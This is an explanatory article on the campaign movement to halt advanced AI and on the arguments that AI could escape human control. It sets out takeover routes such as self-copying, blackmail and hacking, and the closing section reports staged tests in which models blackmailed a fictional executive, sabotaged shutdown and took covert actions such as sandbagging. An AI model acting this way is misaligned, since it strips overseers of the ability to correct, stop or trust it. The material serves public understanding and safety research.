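# Existential risk from AI as a reason for activism

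## The movement and the claim behind it

The movement to halt advanced AI is a loose network of campaign groups, most founded in 2023 or later, whose members believe that artificial intelligence could end human control over the future, or human life altogether. They march, lobby legislators and hand out leaflets, and a few deliberately break the law. Their numbers are small by the standards of mass protest. A handful of people came to the first demonstration in May 2023. In February 2026, more than 300 walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. On 21 November 2026, according to *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026), hundreds marched to Downing Street with placards stating the movement's demand, "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the reason for it, "AI is an extinction threat".

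### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in early 2023, was frontier AI then but is no longer. A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however well it reads them, because it is not general-purpose.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. People who use the term disagree about how near AGI is and what would prove it had arrived. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Campaigners mostly fear superintelligence, and AGI worries them largely because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after it. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher, identified only as Chris, who said experts were warning of a jump "straight past" AGI within one or two years.

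Alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues what its makers and users intend. A misaligned system does not have to be hostile. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone instructs a very powerful system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills all humans in the process because nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to spare them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control, when humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived, provided it was permanent and left people with little say in what came next.

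### From philosophers to protesters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and Bostrom, then at Oxford, were writing about existential risk from AI in the early 2000s, when no existing system could plausibly have posed the danger. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at length for general readers. Sam Altman wrote about the risk on his blog in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. For years, though, the people who took it seriously did not demonstrate. As Morgan (2026) recounts in the magazine *UnHerd*, they worked with laboratories, research centres and think tanks, and were cautious about campaigning in public because they feared not being taken seriously.

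OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, bringing capable AI to a mass audience, and the tone of the debate changed the next spring. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found the methods behind current systems, left Google to speak about the risk. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

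Some critics suspect that the companies promote the extinction story because it makes their products sound powerful. PauseAI's *FAQ* replies that academics and activists with no AI to sell had been giving the warning since the early 2000s, and that most companies took it up only in May 2023. This is a good answer to the charge that the companies invented the idea, but it does little to explain why executives signed in 2023. PauseAI concedes that it cannot know their motives for certain.

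### The groups

Two of the organisations are older than the protests. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under another name in 2000. For most of its history it did technical research into alignment, and it now develops proposals for governing frontier AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

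The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. It makes grants, lobbies governments and publishes open letters. In October 2025 it released a second major statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

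PauseAI took its name from the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who had read Bostrom's book, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). It aims to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately through a binding international treaty. In a 2026 strategy paper, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, report that the group now has more than fifteen national groups and has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023. Fournes has said that the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman reports is PauseAI's largest single funder, spent $17 million in 2024 alone.

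PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded it after the 2023 letter and registered it in California in January 2024. *Holly Elmore*, a Future of Life Institute profile in her own words, describes its goal as a treaty to pause frontier AI until representative oversight is in place and development can continue safely. PauseAI has a similar goal, but in 2026 it publicly withdrew its endorsement of Elmore's leadership. Readers who debated the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, quote its central complaint that Elmore passes moral judgement on individuals who work for AI companies or defend them, whereas PauseAI will condemn harmful actions but not people's character. Some readers who welcomed the break still thought this principle too strict, and others who did not endorse the decision called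 the principle absurd.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024 because they favoured civil disobedience (open, non-violent law-breaking), which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Morgan says Stop AI's goal is a permanent and binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence. Police have arrested several members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and neither founder still belongs to the group.

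Stop The AI Race makes a single, narrower demand. On its page for a march in San Francisco, the group says the chief executive of every leading AI company must publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other company does the same. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people joined an earlier march to Anthropic's office in March 2026. The group's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, is a filmmaker and former AI researcher, and the group traces its campaign to a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025.

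ControlAI, founded in 2023, works mainly by briefing politicians on the danger and pressing for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems. Da Rui and Fournes class it with MIRI as a policy organisation and describe PauseAI's role as building the body of voters that would make politicians act on such briefings. The groups also cooperate. In September 2025, PauseAI announced that its British chapter and ControlAI would jointly host a London launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

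### Are they "anti-AI"?

Reporters often describe the movement as anti-AI. Goldman applies the phrase to both PauseAI and Stop AI, and Morgan writes of an anti-AI social movement in San Francisco. PauseAI objects to the label, stating in its *FAQ* that most of its members "consider themselves techno-optimists" and that many of them work in AI development. It wants to stop only the largest general-purpose systems, and only until developers know how to make them provably safe and the systems are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would remain legal.

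PauseAI offers no survey to support its claim about its members, so the claim is about as reliable as any organisation's description of its own supporters. It does fit some of the people journalists meet. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a feature from October 2026, opens with a PauseAI volunteer who took up biology hoping to extend human life and who, the reporter writes, "is no technophobe".

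The claim about what would stay legal is easier to judge, because it follows from the demand. Stopping the training of more powerful general models would not take away a translation program or a medical scanner. But it would forbid the central business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is building the next, more capable general model. An executive at either company could fairly say that PauseAI opposes AI as the leading companies now practise it, even if it does not object to most AI products. Stop AI's demand is harsher, since its ban would have no planned end, but it also covers only AGI and superintelligence.

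Many protesters object to much more than the risk of extinction. On 20 October 2026, protesters in several American cities demanded that the country "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes AI researchers on extinction and accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. Its partners include Stop The AI Race, National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. Trazzi has relayed the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants in one of Trazzi's protests came from groups opposed to things like data centres.

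Motives are mixed within PauseAI as well. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the strategy paper, guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. This is one organiser's impression of one country, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was conceding that PauseAI might turn into "an anti-AI vehicle".

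PauseAI's leaders see this as a danger to be managed. Da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding" among the ways the movement could fail, meaning that the public comes to see it as hostile to technology and progress. They propose explicitly distancing the movement from general anti-AI feeling, but they do not do so consistently. The London march of February 2026, which they count among their main achievements, had co-organisers who were concerned with the present harms of AI, and one of PauseAI's own campaigns uses the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job".

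Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily lump those who want to destroy technology by violence together with those who want regulation or a pause. He added that the original Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, were "not against technology" either; they fought its unchecked introduction into their trade. On the evidence so far, "anti-AI" fairly describes much of the crowd, but it poorly describes the demands of PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop The AI Race.

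### The argument in three steps

What the groups named above share is a chain of reasoning, although the policy organisations put less weight on its last link:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe.
2. Therefore governments or companies should halt its development, or at least slow it.
3. Therefore a private person who sees this should join a campaign to bring that about.

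A halt can be a pause, which ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met; a moratorium, which has the force of law or treaty; or a ban, which has no planned end.

To conclude from the risk that AI development should halt, one also has to believe that a halt is possible and that it would leave the world safer than careful development would. A person might think the danger is real and still expect a halt to give the lead to whichever developer ignored it. To conclude that one should campaign for a halt, one also has to believe that public pressure influences the people who decide, that one more participant makes some difference, and that the same hours would not do more good elsewhere.

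People stop agreeing with the argument at different steps. One reader who commented on PauseAI's break with Elmore disagreed with pausing AI altogether but thought it incredibly important to spend more on safety, which accepts the first step without the second. According to PauseAI's summary, OpenAI's position in 2023 was that the risk of extinction is real but a pause is impossible, so OpenAI needed to reach superintelligence first. That summary comes from an opponent, but the position is coherent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is somewhere in between. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, which is much less than stopping.

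Others accept the first two steps but stay away from the third. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly backed the six-month pause in 2023, but according to Fournes he deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's organisers in February 2026 that she agreed with them and needed more public support. They now cite her as the reason a movement has to exist.

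People can also accept the later steps without the first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter because he was worried about AI-generated propaganda. A nurse who joined the October walkout over jobs or surveillance may want the freeze as much as anyone in PauseAI, yet find talk of extinction far-fetched.

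## The argument that advanced AI would escape human control

Most campaigners who fear extinction rely on one argument for it, and the argument is older than their movement. Philosophers know it as the problem of power-seeking. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares put it to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. There are shorter versions in MIRI's *The Problem* and PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*. The wording varies, but the argument needs five premises:

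1. People can build AI far more capable than humans, perhaps soon.
2. Training selects for behaviour, so developers neither choose nor know the goals a system ends up with.
3. Most goals, pursued competently, favour acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.
4. A sufficiently capable system could defeat human attempts to stop it.
5. The first serious failure may leave no second attempt.

MIRI uses the word "goal" to describe behaviour. A system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to one particular outcome. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, has the goal of winning in this sense. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop trying to win. Stockfish does this without feelings or desires, and the argument does not require a future AI to have them either.

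### Premise 1: AI far more capable than humans

MIRI's case starts with hardware. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Developers can give an AI system more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the human brain could grow only as far as the birth canal allowed. MIRI then points to the game of Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game, saw no human games, and had surpassed every human player after three days. Because AI passed the best Go players so quickly, MIRI sees no reason why it should stop for long at the level of the best human scientists.

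Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that this process could reinforce itself, because each improved system would be better at making the next improvement. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

AI's success at Go is a questionable guide to how quickly it could advance science, though. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in days, and the rules determine who won, whereas a drug trial takes years no matter who designs it. The idea of an intelligence explosion also has critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad. One reason for doubt is that improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would slow progress even if AI systems did the research without rest.

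MIRI partly agrees. It says a civilisation that thought 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not get the shopping done 100 times faster. But it expects fast thinkers to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. That is a fair reason to think the bottlenecks would ease, but it doesn't show by how much.

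MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. PauseAI declines to give a date, saying that superintelligence might take decades or arrive next month. It argues that people should act as if superintelligence will come soon because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. That is a reason for caution, but not evidence that superintelligence is near.

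Premise 1 would still be true without an intelligence explosion, for example if AI improved steadily for thirty years and ended up far beyond human ability. But people would then have much longer to prepare, which matters a great deal for premise 5.

### Premise 2: nobody chooses the goals

Engineers write most software line by line, but they train modern AI models. They start with a network containing a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and score its output. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score. After a vast number of repetitions, the network performs well. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but not what the numbers come to represent, and they cannot easily tell what the numbers represent by inspecting them afterwards.

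Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their description of the product as "a mostly-working answer stumbled upon by gradient descent". The campaign group PauseAI says more bluntly on its website, "Nobody understands how AI models work". Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, is more careful. He told an interviewer that researchers have a good rough idea of what a network is doing but lose track once it gets complicated. MIRI also acknowledges some real progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks.

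Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to evolution to explain how a system that behaves well in training can have the wrong goals. Natural selection "trained" humans on a single score, roughly how many copies of their genes reached later generations. Humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with a high score, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than the score itself. Their craving for such food tracked good nutrition well enough on the savannah, but stopped doing so once people invented ice cream and junk food.

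The worry is that training could give an AI goals its developers didn't intend. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters like accurate answers, but they also like flattery, so the model could end up pursuing approval rather than accuracy. Nobody would notice much difference while being accurate was the easiest way to win approval, but a far more capable system might find other ways to win it.

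MIRI calls the problem of choosing a safe goal for an AI system outer alignment, and the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system inner alignment. The paperclip story, in which a system pursues exactly what someone asked for but the request was badly worded, illustrates the first problem. MIRI considers the second more fundamental. It thinks developers are so far from being able to give a system a chosen goal that they need not yet worry about choosing the wrong one.

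Some scientists think a very intelligent system would share our values anyway. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care that killing all humans is wrong. Bostrom (2012) had already given the standard reply in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He named this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to get things. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, a system could know everything humans have written about ethics and pass any test on it without the knowledge affecting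 what it pursues.

Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare is possible. He says that deliberate effort might produce one that values human welfare, although he suspects it would be technically easier to build one that values only the digits of pi. So the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but it leaves open how often developers would fail to build a kind superintelligence.

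The argument relies on an analogy with evolution, which can be challenged. Unlike natural selection, developers have aims and can look ahead. They test their models, change the scoring when they dislike the results, and train on a large body of human writing that is full of human values. The analogy is also based on a single case, humans. MIRI concedes that gradient descent is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them, and that this is the similarity that matters.

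Lawfare's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to settle three questions, and perhaps cannot, including how hard alignment will be. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier complains that they do not fully explain some of their premises. Few experts would dispute a modest form of premise 2, that developers cannot currently check what goals, if any, a model has. OpenAI said as much in 2023, when it admitted having no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. The stronger claim, that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly have goals hostile to human survival, goes well beyond that admission, and the analogy alone cannot establish it.

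### Premise 3: most goals favour resources and survival

Even if an AI ends up with the wrong goals, most wrong goals sound harmless. Why would a system whose only goal is to compute digits of pi threaten anyone?

In two papers in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any kind would show certain "basic drives", by which, as Bostrom reports, he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites him for the simplest case, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Bostrom liked the idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but do so because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

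Bostrom's own name for the idea is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with almost any aim, and he lists five that a wide range of agents would have reason to pursue:

- staying in existence, since a system that no longer runs cannot work towards its goal;
- keeping its final goals as they are, since a future version with different goals would work towards something else;
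- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

PauseAI gives the example of an AI with the task of calculating pi. The AI might work out that it would get further by using every computer in the world. It would also get further if nobody switched it off.

Giving an AI a modest goal does not guarantee that it will behave modestly. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Each check adds a little less certainty than the one before, but as long as checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has a reason to continue and to gather more resources to do so.

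A small calculation shows why people expect AI systems with most goals to avoid being switched off. Suppose a system can reach only one outcome if it allows itself to be switched off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If the outcome its goal ranks highest is picked at random from the four, staying on is best in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes available instead of three, staying on is best in 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved a formal theorem on power-seeking using similar reasoning.

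Counting possible goals can show that avoiding shutdown suits most of them, but not which goals a trained system will have, because training does not pick goals at random. Developers could reward a system for accepting shutdown, and if that worked, the system would be one of the exceptions. MIRI's version of the argument, in which most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing ones, has the same gap. It is persuasive only to someone who already accepts from premise 2 that developers have little say in which ticket they draw. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a standard reference for this part of the argument, assigned probabilities to it rather than treating it as a proof.

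Bostrom lists further exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. It might not seek more resources if it lacks the technology to acquire them efficiently, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. His most alarming conclusions therefore concern a superintelligence with no serious competitors.

Other critics go further and deny that trained models have stable goals at all. A chatbot will play a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, and it is hard to identify a goal it pursues in both. MIRI itself describes today's training methods as rewarding local behaviours more than producing "an internally consistent agent" that robustly pursues one goal. MIRI concludes that developers cannot install a good goal, but a critic can conclude that the system may have no goal to defend, and so no obvious reason to resist being switched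 off.

MIRI replies that systems like ChatGPT seem to lack persistent aims and are bad at long projects. It thinks these are the same defect, and that companies are being paid to fix it. It argues that anything able to carry out a complicated plan over months, despite repeated disruptions, must keep returning to its objective. MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than its predecessors and acted more tenaciously.

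The reply works against anyone who expects AI agents to stay aimless, but it is less successful in showing that a persistent agent must also resist being stopped. A good builder will work around bad weather and late deliveries to finish an extension, but will still stop if the owner cancels the job. Perhaps training can produce AI systems that behave the same way. MIRI thinks not, because cancellation, like bad weather, is an obstacle to finishing the job. Reasoning alone will not settle the disagreement, though experiments might.

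### Premise 4: people could not stop it

To show how a conflict with a superintelligence would go, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI regards this as the minimum to expect from a superintelligence, and compares the likely outcome to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century.

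PauseAI is more specific about methods. It says an AI system could copy itself onto rented computers, earn money and hire people with it, blackmail others, or use unknown software flaws to break into machines across the internet. It also says the danger requires only one superintelligent system to attempt a takeover.

Many people find this hard to believe because the system would depend on us for everything. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this objection from newspapers, books and interviews, and rebuilt it as a formal argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. They could choose differently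 at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

The objection has some distinguished supporters. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in *Noema* magazine that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, since it would need us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was going on and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of misuse.)

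Swoboda and colleagues reply by separating the checkpoints before superintelligence exists from those after, and they have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could gain resources and access that nobody gave it, by making money on the financial markets and hacking into military networks. It would foresee an attempt to switch it off, and could spread copies of itself or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

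This argument is convincing up to a point, but much of it follows from the definition, since a system that could outwit everyone at everything could get round a kill switch. The definition doesn't establish that the first system to try would be that good. There might be a period when systems are clever enough to attempt an escape but not to succeed. PauseAI assumes that a rational system would wait until it could win, but a system might misjudge its chances, as people do. MIRI compares the contest to chess, an analogy it borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The comparison obscures the possibility of a failed attempt because chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Lawfare's reviewer also considers it unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

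Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence, the decision to build it, more promising, but they see two obstacles. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, but new models often have abilities their developers did not predict. People would also have to cooperate in not building it, but companies gain by continuing development. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

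The psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic about AI doom, has simple advice for anyone worried about a malevolent and all-powerful computer: "don't build one". The protest group PauseAI ends its argument that a takeover is likely with almost the same words. Pinker assumes that sensible people will stop in time, but PauseAI doubts that they will unless someone makes them. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote a rebuttal of the checkpoints objection, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

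### Premise 5: no second attempt

Engineers normally learn from their failures. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and designers acted on what they found. MIRI accepts that ordinary AI development works this way too. Models misbehave, developers adjust them, and the next version is better.

Proponents of this argument expect testing to break down once a system becomes able to take over if it tries. Earlier tests take place while the system lacks that option, and a test that gave it the option would itself be the catastrophe. MIRI compares this to choosing someone for a position of great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, which would reveal very little about them. A system with bad goals and reasonable foresight would behave well for as long as that was its best policy, so developers would not learn much from years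 of good conduct. PauseAI adds that a successful takeover would be permanent, because a system in control of the world could prevent any rival from displacing it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that capability will jump sharply. If capability rises in small steps, the first systems that try to escape human control will be bad at it. They will get caught, and researchers will study them. On the discussion forum LessWrong, where MIRI's essay is titled *The problem*, one commenter complained that its perspective relies heavily on very fast progress. The commenter thought that three years of work with near-human systems, before anyone had an obvious superintelligence, would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. Lawfare's third unsettled question is likewise what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

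MIRI argues that early warning signs may not stop dangerous AI development, largely because of how people would respond to them. It expects the first systems that attempt deception to be clumsy, so observers will laugh at them and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Developers who train away the visible signs may teach the system to hide the deception. If a careful company becomes alarmed and stops, a careless one can carry on. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, the economy may depend so heavily on AI that shutting it down looks unaffordable.

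These predictions about how companies and governments will respond to warnings could come true, but they are much less certain than the point about board games. Someone can accept premises 1 to 4 and still believe that humanity will get several attempts if they expect slow progress toward superintelligence and reasonably competent institutions, but probably not if they expect the final stage to take months.

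### From losing control to dying out

MIRI gives three ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction, which none of the five premises mentions. A system pursuing some unrelated goal could take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. It could remove people as a threat, since humans who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. Or it could kill them by accident, by covering the planet with machinery whose waste heat made it uninhabitable. MIRI compares such a system to builders who clear a site without thinking about the crabgrass.

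Optimists sometimes argue that a superintelligence might keep humans as trading partners. They appeal to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. It gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. According to MIRI, the horses' survival then depended on how much people cared about them for sentimental reasons.

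The example also shows how much the argument depends on premise 2. Some people still keep horses because they are fond of them. A superintelligence with even a slight regard for human beings might leave them a small part of the world with little effect on its other aims. PauseAI accepts that a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but it considers extinction one of the most likely results and expects any survivors to fare badly, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

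### The gradual version

A newer argument holds that humans could permanently lose control without a takeover or any AI system plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking, or refusing to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger part is that these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects us, because nobody has ever lived without it.

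AI could remove the economy's need for human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody wants their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the money goes to others, and the economy gradually shifts towards producing what they want. Companies that keep humans making their decisions would also lose business to companies that let AI make them.

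Governments would change in a similar way, since one that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less to fear from its citizens than one that needs their labour. Harmful ideas have also been limited in the past because those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, such ideas can survive without healthy human communities. These changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on persuading voters and legislators to let them continue.

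Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible end points, and they consider even the milder one an enormous loss because humanity would no longer direct its own future. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but most economic activity does not involve them. In the harsher one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

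The two versions need different things to be true:

| Premise | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable AI | AI far beyond human ability | AI that does most human work better or more cheaply |
| 2. Unchosen goals | Needed | Not needed; the AI systems may do just what their owners ask |
| 3. Goals that favour power | Needed | Not needed; competition between firms and between states supplies the pressure |
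| 4. People cannot stop it | The system defeats them | People fail to act together while they still have influence |
| 5. No second attempt | The first serious failure is final | There are many chances to act, but the end state is irreversible |

Solving alignment would defeat the argument that AI could suddenly take over, but it would barely weaken the argument that humans could lose control gradually. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems are not enough to prevent this gradual loss of control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

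Their account depends most heavily on the fourth row of the table. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would notice they were losing their jobs and influence, and would do something about it. He complains that writers on gradual disempowerment include every kind of feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the kinds that would slow the process, so in their scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Disruptive technology, he says, has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites of 1811–12 to the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, and may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

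He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a strong tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls its country's economy, so either might slow or redirect AI for reasons of its own. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when the expectation of superhuman AI is enough to provoke a reaction that changes how AI develops. A prediction of catastrophe could therefore lead people to prevent it.

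Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios are too smooth, but not all of his examples support him. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes, which he also mentions, work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. Differences between countries could also work against restraint, if the cautious ones lose ground to the rest. Jedlička does not claim that people would win, and he leaves open both disempowerment and an attempted takeover by AI. His strongest point is that resistance, if it can work at all, has the best chance while economies and governments still depend on people. He counts today's strikes, hunger strikes and public warnings about existential risk among the early signs of resistance.

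## What the behaviour of present systems shows

Until recently, people who warned about losing control of AI argued mostly from chess programs, evolution and thought experiments about paperclips. Campaigners can now also cite what AI systems did in staged tests in 2025 and to real companies in 2026. How much this behaviour proves depends on why it happened. A model may have acquired a goal that nobody intended, as premise 2 of the argument predicts. It may have been seeking a high score, because training rewards high scores however the model gets them. It may have been playing a role that the test's designers had largely written for it, or the people running it may have been careless. These explanations can overlap, since a habit of getting high scores by any means is also something developers did not intend.

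### Staged tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which 16 models from several companies were given the job of handling a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him over the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) repeats Anthropic's conclusion that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to cause this kind of harm, and did so through deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

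The scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, with a guilty secret, a deadline and few other ways out, so a model trained on a vast amount of human fiction might have just continued the story. Anthropic's data count somewhat against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model performing for its examiners would more likely have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being tested. The study shows what models can do in circumstances arranged by researchers, but it doesn't measure how often those circumstances would arise.

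Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether models would let people switch them off. It gave OpenAI's o3 a series of easy maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that o3 faced conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept being switched off. They repeated the test with an instruction that shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. In a longer paper that September, Palisade reported that some other models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit orders not to, in up to 97% of runs.

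Training that pushed the models hard to finish tasks explains these results better than a fear of dying does. A system that resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task still fits premise 3, which does not require fear. But o3 stopped resisting once the instruction was plain, and if one clear sentence is enough to do that, the tendency cannot be very strong in that model.

Also in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train such behaviour away. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and taught two models to consult written rules against them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

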